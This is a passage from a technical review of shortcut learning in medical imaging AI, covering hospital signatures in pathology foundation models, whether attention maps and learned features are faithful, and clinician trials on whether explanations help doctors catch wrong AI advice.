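Next, the investigator would run the classifier on the original but replace the head's output with the one it produced on the copy. The drop in the score, *H*, measures how much of the effect passes through the head. Suppose the score is 0.70 with the text and 0.50 without it, so *T* is 0.20. If replacing the head's output lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.65, *H* is 0.05 and the head accounts for a quarter of the effect.

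| Effect of the text on the score | Effect of replacing the head's output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The head may detect the text, but the classifier doesn't rely on it |
| Large | Nearly as large | The classifier relies on the text, mainly through this head |
| Large | Small | The classifier relies on the text, mainly through other parts |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi expect the last of these results. To confirm it, the investigator would replace the outputs of more heads until the replaced heads together accounted for most of the effect.

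The experiment would need two controls. Painting over an equally large area without text would show how much the painting itself changes the score. Running the same procedure on a classifier with a planted text shortcut would show whether the method can detect one. Swapping text between patients with and without the disease would also help, in case the classifier responds to particular words rather than to the presence of text.

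To find out whether the shortcut harms patients, the investigator would test the model's accuracy on images from a hospital that labels them differently, once with the text visible and once with it painted over. If accuracy is poor with the text and improves without it, the text caused at least some of the errors.

As a related experiment for future work, Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose training one model on X-rays with consistent text and another on the same number without text. They also recommend removing text from training images as a remedy. Developers can do this without examining any attention heads, although Muhumuza and Kalenzi say it requires knowing which heads to target. For example, developers could use the software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which removed all the text and markers from 88.5% of test X-rays. Another 8.9% had none to remove.

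## Pathology models that carry the hospital's signature

The laboratory that prepares a tissue slide influences the colour and texture of every part of the image, so software can't paint over these traces the way it can paint over a label in the corner of an X-ray.

### From a slide to one prediction

A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, slices it thinly and usually stains it with hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs it under magnification. At a common setting, four pixels span a thousandth of a millimetre, so tissue 15 millimetres wide produces an image 60,000 pixels wide. A typical X-ray model takes an image 224 pixels wide.

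Software therefore cuts the slide into tiles, from hundreds to tens of thousands of them. *GCE-MIL* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A foundation model turns each tile $i$ into an embedding $h_i$, a list of numbers that describes the tile (1,024 numbers in this case). A small second network gives the tile a raw score $z_i$, converts the raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and averages the embeddings using those weights:

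$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad h_{\text{slide}}=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Three tiles with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction for the whole slide. The second network learns only from slide-level diagnoses, so nobody has to label thousands of tiles.

Many developers take an existing foundation model and train only the small second part. Anything the foundation model records about the laboratory is then available to every diagnostic model built on it.

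### Recognisable hospitals in a public archive

The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with more than 20,000 digital slides, has supplied training data for much of this field. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from over 3,000 of the archive's patients with six types of cancer. It lists several ways a hospital can leave a trace on its slides. Freezing tissue and fixing it in formalin cause different distortions. Laboratories use different stain recipes and staining times, scanners vary in calibration and image compression, and hospitals treat different patients.

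A convolutional network identified which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between patients probably explain little of this performance. Standard methods for making slide colours more alike lowered the AUROC only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

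The researchers also imitated a hospital signature. They randomly picked 23 of 69 patients from one hospital and trained networks to recognise those 23. When all 23 slides had an artificial staining fault, the networks reached an AUROC of 1.00. Converting the images to greyscale reduced it only to 0.934.

To find out whether such signatures inflate reported accuracy, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the archive. The usual way puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets. The alternative keeps each hospital entirely in one or the other. Some of the AUROCs were:

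| Predicted from the slide | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucus-producing type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

The networks could predict 56 characteristics with hospitals mixed, but 20 of these were no longer detectable with hospitals kept apart. Some of the 20 were rare mutations, for which chance may have contributed to the result. Characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained detectable.

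This ordinary test was enough to show that many results from the archive were too optimistic. The researchers also looked at the internal activity of the network that recognised hospitals. When they plotted it for breast cancer, the tiles ran from mostly purple to mostly pink, which suggests that staining is a major source of the signature. But this finding did not solve the problem, because correcting the colours left most of it in place.

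### Do tiles group by hospital or by tissue?

Foundation models train on far more slides than Howard's networks did, and one might hope that the variety would teach them to ignore the laboratory. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five sources, mostly hospitals and tissue suppliers. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated:

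$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same source}}$$

If 30 of a tile's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its source, the ratio is 0.75. Over all tiles, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the older version it was meant to improve on.

A simple classifier could identify the source from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. This gap slightly exaggerates the models' weakness on cancer type, because some tiles contain too little tissue structure to reveal it, while every tile has been processed in a laboratory.

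The study's analysis of errors is more informative. De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, for wrong answers, checked the source of the neighbours that had voted for the wrong type. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five sources had supplied slides. If the source made no difference, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own source. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. In effect, a breast tile was misclassified as colon because it resembled colon tiles from the same laboratory.

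A vote among neighbours uses the whole embedding, whereas a trained classifier could learn to ignore the parts that describe the laboratory. De Jong and colleagues found that a trained classifier was also more likely to misclassify the tiles that the vote got wrong for source-related reasons. This suggests that the source may affect trained classifiers too, but some tiles may be hard for both methods.

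Kömen and colleagues followed in 2025 with PathoROB, a public benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its robustness index leaves out neighbours that match a tile in both tissue and hospital, or in neither, because they can't show which of the two matters more. If $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and $OS$ the number with another tissue class from the same hospital, then:

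$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

With nine neighbours of the first kind and six of the second, the index is 0.6. A model organised entirely by biology would score 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in Kömen's study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Correcting the stain and adjusting the embeddings together didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

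A single index can hide a good deal, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, showed for 20 models. On PathoROB's lymph node slides, between 54% and 90% of tiles didn't count towards the index at all, because their nearest neighbours matched them in both respects or in neither. Grisi and colleagues instead searched outwards from every tile until they had found five neighbours of each informative kind. They compared the average distances, $d$:

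$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

If the same tissue from other hospitals is at distance 0.2 and different tissue from the same hospital is at 0.3, the margin is the difference divided by the sum, or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Virchow2, one of the two best models, had a median margin of 0.2. But for 13% of its tiles, the same tissue from other hospitals was no closer than different tissue from the same hospital. For Hibou-L, the worst model, the share was 99%.

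Yet a simple classifier could tell tumour from normal tissue in Hibou-L's embeddings with 97% accuracy. As with the X-ray models, grouping by hospital becomes dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Grisi and colleagues examined this with a PathoROB test that trains classifiers on sets where that correlation gets steadily stronger. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals represented in training and 0.64 to 0.85 at other hospitals.

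Developers can use the margin to compare foundation models before building a diagnostic product and avoid those most likely to pick up the shortcut. But the margin requires hospital labels and can't reveal a cue that nobody has labelled. Grisi and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for an external test.

Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models on eleven realistic image changes and found them consistently more robust than older convolutional networks, though increasing model size brought diminishing returns. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well under controlled changes in staining and scanning, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied stains.

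Controlled changes can also help identify the cause of a failure. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate staining differences with known, measurable targets and record how a model's performance changes. A developer could use the results to find which staining property lowers performance, without examining the model's internal parts.

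### Attention maps over tiles

The usual way to explain a pathology model's prediction is to colour each tile of the slide by its attention weight. This needs no extra computation, since the model has already computed the weights. But training adjusts the weights only to make the slide's prediction more accurate, and *GCE-MIL* objects to reusing them as evidence for that prediction.

In the earlier example, suppose the last layer adds up evidence for cancer, and the three tiles contain 0.1, 0.2 and 5 units of it. Multiplying these amounts by the tiles' weights gives contributions of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.45. The third tile accounts for most of the score, yet it is the dimmest on the map. A weight also doesn't show whether the evidence is for or against cancer, so a bright tile may contain evidence against it.

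*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) makes the same criticism, that tiles with low attention can still contribute substantially. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the tiles with the most attention may be redundant, and are not guaranteed to lead the model to the same answer on their own. To measure this, it gives a model more and more of the selected tiles and records how quickly the model's confidence rises, which is a better test than asking whether the map looks sensible.

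*DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared attention maps with known tumour locations on a few slides of lymph nodes. On slides without any tumour, the attention maps always had strongly highlighted regions. The way software draws such maps makes this almost inevitable. It rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$a'_i=\frac{a_i-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

On a healthy slide with 10,000 tiles, the weights might all lie between 0.00009 and 0.00011. The model would treat the tiles almost equally, but the top one would still appear at full brightness. *DTFD-MIL* also drew maps from each tile's estimated probability of tumour, and most of the false regions disappeared. The comparison covers only five slides, judged by eye, so it is weak evidence of how often attention maps mislead in practice.

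Some designs avoid the problem by making the slide's score an exact sum of contributions from its regions. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* describes one such method, Additive MIL. But even an exact map of these contributions would be a poor way to find a hospital signature, because the stain is in every tile and a model that relied on it might well highlight the tumour.

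### Features for cells, stain and ink

Internal features could in principle separate a stain from the tissue it colours. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), Le, Shen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such features in a pathology encoder at the company PathAI. Some of the features it produced were for carcinoma, blood cells and mucin, while others responded to staining, blur and ink. They report that the biological features also emerged in a collection from outside the original domain. They didn't use any of the features to remove a hospital's signal.

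Pathologists seem able to recognise many such features. In a blinded study of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting them, two pathologists judged 82% of the image panels to show a single concept, including those for all 50 features that the software had classed that way. The tool ranks features by how well they identify a diagnosis, which makes sense for studying disease but could rank a stain feature very low.

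When a computer matches features to biology, an encoder with more features could look more biological than it is, because it has more chances of a match. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares encoders by whether their features correspond to cell identities. To correct for differences in feature count, it first sorts every encoder's features into the same number of groups.

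*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed features. The researchers had matched images of the same prostate tissue from two scanning set-ups, A and B, with 8,141 images from each. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the 768 numbers from a foundation model into 3,840 features. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two set-ups apart and ranked the features by how strongly they indicated B. Finally, they set the highest-ranked features to zero and trained another classifier, on images from A only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

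Many of the scanner-linked features responded to the same pieces of tissue in both sets of images, so someone naming them from pictures might easily have mistaken them for tissue features. The link to the scanner was detectable because both scans in each pair showed the same biology.

The table shows the AUROC for predicting relapse. The last four rows are sets with other differences in preparation or scanning, none of which the researchers used for training:

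| Images | Original embedding | All 3,840 features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Set-up B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| "Spot" | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| "Thin" | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| "Thick" | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| "Long" | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

The gains are small. On set-ups A and B, most of the improvement came from the sparse autoencoder, before anyone removed a feature. The original model did as well on B as on A, so the scanner difference that the researchers learned to remove had not been lowering its performance. Its performance fell on the other four sets, where the best results required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features, which is hardly a precise repair. Removing so many may work partly because a classifier with 340 inputs has less opportunity to learn accidents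 of its training data. A developer would also need images from the new settings to discover that 3,500 was the right number. On the "thin" set, the original embedding remained better.

All the images came from one hospital's collection, so the experiment removed scanner-linked features rather than a hospital's signature. It is still the most direct attempt among these feature studies. Witte and colleagues also describe ProtoMIL, a related method in which experts pick out features for ink or staining faults and switch them off.

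Retraining the foundation model is a strong alternative. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* applied one recipe to ten models, raising their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improving their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) improved every model it tested by 0.05 to 0.37, though tissue classes became slightly less distinct in one collection. Neither result is directly comparable with those of *EXPOSE*, which used a different measure of robustness, but fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to identify a feature.

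### What pathologists think of the explanations

Developers can use a robustness index or a list of features, but a pathologist reading a slide usually sees a coloured overlay. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked all 15 pathologists in a German university hospital's pathology department to judge five kinds of overlay. The overlays accompanied a model for Gleason grading, which rates prostate cancer by its growth pattern, in practice from 3 to 5. They were saliency maps computed within each tile, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, rather than maps of attention across tiles.

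The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of ten slides. They preferred Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also highlights broad areas, over methods that scatter colour across individual pixels. They agreed in 29 evaluations that the explanations were helpful, in 27 that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy, and in 36 that the explanations made it easier to understand.

These are measures of acceptance. Manz and colleagues didn't compare the pathologists' grading with and without the overlays, and they chose slides on which the model was generally accurate. On such slides, trusting the model more does no harm, so the ratings can't show whether an overlay would help a pathologist reject a wrong grade. The researchers say this needs further study.

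Some participants' difficulties suggest that understanding how a model works might not help people oversee it. They found it hard to tell the model's grades from the explanation of those grades. One type of overlay caused confusion because it marked the most influential areas in red, which pathologists were used to seeing as a sign of malignancy.

A display error also made one of the two Grad-CAM overlays highlight the inverse of the areas it should have. Grad-CAM still ranked second of the five methods. The pathologists could also see a separate Grad-CAM overlay for each grade, which they preferred in 33 of the 44 evaluations, and this may have kept Grad-CAM from ranking lower. Manz and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for broad highlighted regions.

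## Clinicians given right and wrong AI advice with explanations

A pathologist may like an AI's explanatory overlay and still accept the wrong grade that comes with it. To test whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong and give some participants the same advice without an explanation. Most studies leave out either the wrong advice or the group that gets no explanation.

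### Heat maps that gave a biased model away

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan included both right and wrong AI advice in a trial that *JAMA* published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read the histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. The trial measured accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to the medical news site MDedge.

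The clinicians read two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They saw a model's predictions for six other cases, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The team had trained it to recognise age, so its maps highlighted bones outside the lungs. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, says in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another model linked heart failure to being overweight, and its maps highlighted body fat. The second cue is less absurd, because obesity does raise the risk of heart failure. But both models' maps showed that the evidence came from the wrong place, which is what people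 hope a map will show when a model uses a shortcut.

The table shows how far accuracy moved from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| AI advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw the maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have slightly lowered accuracy, or they may have restored up to about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models. The researchers concluded that the maps did not reduce the harm, which is a little stronger than the data support. It is very unlikely, though, that the maps restored all the lost accuracy, because even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about 4 points less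 accurate than with no AI.

The maps' apparent benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points, is no more secure, because the two intervals overlap heavily.

According to Jabbour, the explanations failed because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted collarbone doesn't make it obvious that the model is using age. A busy doctor could take it for noise, or for a sign that the software had used the whole image. Participants also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern, whereas a developer could look through hundreds of maps. And they were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to ask why a pneumonia detector was relying on bones.

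### Marked regions against similar cases

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland compared two kinds of explanation in a 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from ChestAId, which the researchers described as an AI tool about as good as an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and the researchers randomly varied which two. The physicians could accept, modify or reject the advice.

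One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical X-ray of the disease ChestAId had named.

| | Marked regions | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

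Radiologists prepared the advice, drew the boxes and chose the typical cases for ChestAId, a fictional AI system. The explanations therefore couldn't show how a model reached its advice or whether it used a shortcut. A map from a real model might have led a physician to a chest drain or a side marker. These boxes came from people trying to imitate a good AI system, so they presumably marked places where the suggested disease could plausibly be. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of how persuasive each format is.

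The study also had no group that received the advice alone. The 7.5-point gap with right advice could therefore mean that the boxes helped, that the similar cases hindered, or both. For the same reason, we can't tell whether either format helped the physicians who rejected wrong advice to do so.

When the advice was wrong, the two formats differed by 2.5 points across 429 answers. Treating those answers as independent gives a 95% interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a difference.

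The researchers did find a difference in speed between the two formats. Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The physicians seem not to have been aware of it. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the tool's usefulness didn't differ significantly between the formats, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

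Physicians' accuracy depended much more on the particular X-ray than on the format. When ChestAId mislabeled a pneumonia as congested blood vessels, 24 of 45 physicians still diagnosed it correctly, compared with 8 of 58 when it mislabeled a broken rib as a lung nodule.

### Adding an explanation to the same advice

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without explanations in mammography. In the study, 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms and scored each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Of the 30 suggested scores, 8 were wrong, mostly by one point. Some radiologists could open only the suggested score, some could also open a heat map, and some could open the score, a heat map and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass.

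The radiologists scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Everyone received the same suggestions for the same images, so part of that gap may be because the breasts with wrong suggestions were harder to score. But the radiologists' errors matched the suggestions in direction and size, which harder images alone wouldn't produce. The groups with and without explanations made about the same number of errors.

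The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before they looked at the suggested score. They looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. As with ChestAId, a radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand. The researchers split the 92 participants among seven groups, four of which tested something else, so the relevant groups were probably small and the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

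The four other groups all had the explanations. First, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, one watched a video about its pitfalls, one watched a mixture of the two, and one watched nothing. Their error rates didn't differ significantly either, which suggests that a warning about pitfalls may not be enough to reduce errors.

When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, so rejecting advice was not in itself a sign of good judgement. Overall, they got 64% of the scores right, and they would have got 73% right by accepting every suggestion.

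Experience may protect radiologists from wrong AI advice more than a heat map does, though the evidence is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the readers' confidence. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience.

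Results from hand-drawn maps may not apply to real ones. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested saliency maps from a real model with an accuracy of 88.0%. They first compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad because it was the most truthful to the model. They then asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans.

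The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the map, according to a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The review reports that the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. When the maps changed the neurosurgeons' minds, 31% of the changes were for the worse. The neurosurgeons ended up about as accurate as the model, which is roughly what one would expect if they mostly adopted its answers.

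A study in a real emergency department had a similar result. Carlile and colleagues (2020) added a pneumonia model with Grad-CAM maps to the routine reading of X-rays for COVID-19. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response, even though the model was accurate. This is evidence against assuming that people act on a map just because it is on the screen. The study can't separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction, since the physicians seem to have acted on neither.

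The clearest gain over unexplained advice comes from an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), summarised in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without annotations to 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. The annotations improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians when the advice was correct, but had no significant effect on the radiologists. An arrow to the right spot helps a doctor who might have overlooked it, which has little to do with catching the AI's mistakes.

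### Explanations in words

Many newer models can justify a finding in a sentence or two that gives its location, size and severity. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. This is probably the most informative of these experiments about oversight, because the explanations came from a working model, the model was wrong 30% of the time, and every participant also read 20 images with no explanation.

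They read 20 more with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The same classifier made all the predictions, but the researchers told the participants that there were four different AI models.

Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only the written explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. The written explanation alone also made participants agree with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

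Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. This is different from faithfulness, since a sentence can be true of the X-ray without being the model's reason. The ratings turned out to matter a good deal:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convinces the reader, who is right to agree | Makes the reader doubt a good answer |
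| AI wrong | Makes a bad answer look sound | Helps the reader notice the error |

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the answer (top left and bottom right), text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When they didn't match, the map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and text and map together lowered it by 3.9, though the 3.9-point drop could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was fairly accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

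The bottom right corner shows that explanations can help people catch errors. But a hospital can't select only the cases where the explanation's quality matches the answer's, because it would need to know which answers were wrong. Developers might be able to build models whose explanations get visibly worse when the answer is wrong, but a fluent language model seems likely to give convincing explanations even for wrong answers.

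The participants' preferences did not match these results. They ranked the written explanations first and the maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also judged the model with maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text. They spent an average of 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with both kinds.

### More trust and better calibration

Studies of explanations often measure trust and treat an increase as good news. Some arithmetic shows how an explanation can raise both trust and accuracy without making anyone better at spotting errors. Take a yes-or-no question on which the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If clinicians accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is:

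$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose clinicians accept 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 90% and 65% with one. The explanation makes them slightly more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Trust calibration depends on the gap between the two rates, which stays at 25 points.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
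|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| 43% | 59.4% | 58.7% |

In the first row, the explanation leads to more correct diagnoses, but a note telling clinicians to trust the software more could have produced the same gain. The second row uses the share of correct findings that a convolutional network reported in Hanoi after training in the United States. There the extra trust does slight harm, just when a hospital most needs its clinicians to question the software.

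The ChestAId results fit this pattern. With three-quarters of the advice correct, the group shown marked regions was right about 76% of the time and the group shown similar cases about 71%. A hospital choosing between them might well prefer marked regions because they lead clinicians to agree faster with a tool that is usually right, but that reason would hold only while the tool remained usually right.

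Clinicians may also accept wrong AI advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study outside imaging with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar pattern among 94 radiographers and radiography students. Their model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Participants saw its heat map and then its diagnosis. Their trust in the model fell during the study, as it should have, but its feedback still didn't help them when it was wrong.

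### What 51 studies measured

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians judged explanations of medical imaging AI, and found 51. The table counts only those that measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
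| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The last row bears most directly on oversight. Two of its four other studies found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time. According to the review, they did so even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did best with the simplest version of the AI's advice and became less accurate as the researchers added detail to the explanation.

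Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the evidence in the other rows is weaker than it looks. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. At least one of the 23 benefits for diagnosis also came mainly from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although, as it acknowledges elsewhere, the prediction accounted for nearly all of that rise.

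The review also leaves out the Michigan trial and the ChestAId experiment. It excluded explanations that people had designed by hand, which would account for ChestAId but not for Michigan, where a model produced the maps. Together the two had 677 participants, while the 51 studies in the review had 861 in total. Leaving them out also affects the review's conclusions, because Ud Din and colleagues remark on the lack of randomised trials. The review also omits Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

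Its count of studies in real clinical use is inconsistent. It lists four prospective studies with real patients, including one that reported better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres, but elsewhere it calls Carlile and colleagues' work the only real-world prospective study it identified. A reader who saw only the second statement would conclude that explanations have never worked in practice, which the evidence does not support.

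An older review by Rosenbacke and colleagues had similar findings on trust. Of its ten studies, five reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. One of the ten, on chemotherapy prescriptions, found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept recommendations but didn't help them identify the incorrect ones.

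### Similar cases, opposing arguments and named concepts

Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that prompt clinicians to make comparisons. The two studies that found explanations protected against wrong advice both tested this kind, and both came from a group led by Federico Cabitza. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists gaining most. In the other, ten clinicians saw one argument for a diagnosis and one against it, which improved their accuracy and trust calibration compared with a single prediction.

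Two opposing arguments might help because the clinician has to go back to the image to choose between them. A heat map or a confident sentence supports the answer already on the screen, so the easiest response is to agree. The idea deserves a large trial, but the evidence so far comes from 26 people and one research group, and the gain from similar cases was about two points.

Similar cases did worse than marked regions in the ChestAId experiment, but this may not contradict Cabitza's idea. The physicians saw only one example, and it always illustrated the diagnosis that the tool had proposed, so it was closer to a supporting argument than to a comparison. Showing an example of the disease next to an example of its most likely alternative would have tested the idea better.

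The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations has another weakness. In an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual images beat two kinds of saliency map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not medical experts, and none of those measures shows whether anyone caught an error. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* tested nine radiologists on breast ultrasound, but it gave them matching examples together with the model's estimate of the cancer risk, so any improvement could have come from the estimate.

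Some evidence also supports explanations in clinical terms. The review compares three studies of prostate MRI. In two, each with ten radiologists, heat maps either did not improve lesion detection or earned poor ratings, mainly because they highlighted the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with an interactive system that gave explanations using named concepts. The studies differed in other ways, so the concepts may not be the cause. In a larger study of fetal ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks useful in roughly three-quarters of cases, though this is again a measure of opinion.

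One small study is evidence against both approaches. Six clinicians who saw named attributes and typical examples became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether or not the predictions were correct. Ud Din and colleagues wrongly discuss this result among the failings of heat maps, which makes the contrast between the types of explanation look sharper than it is.

### Newer trials

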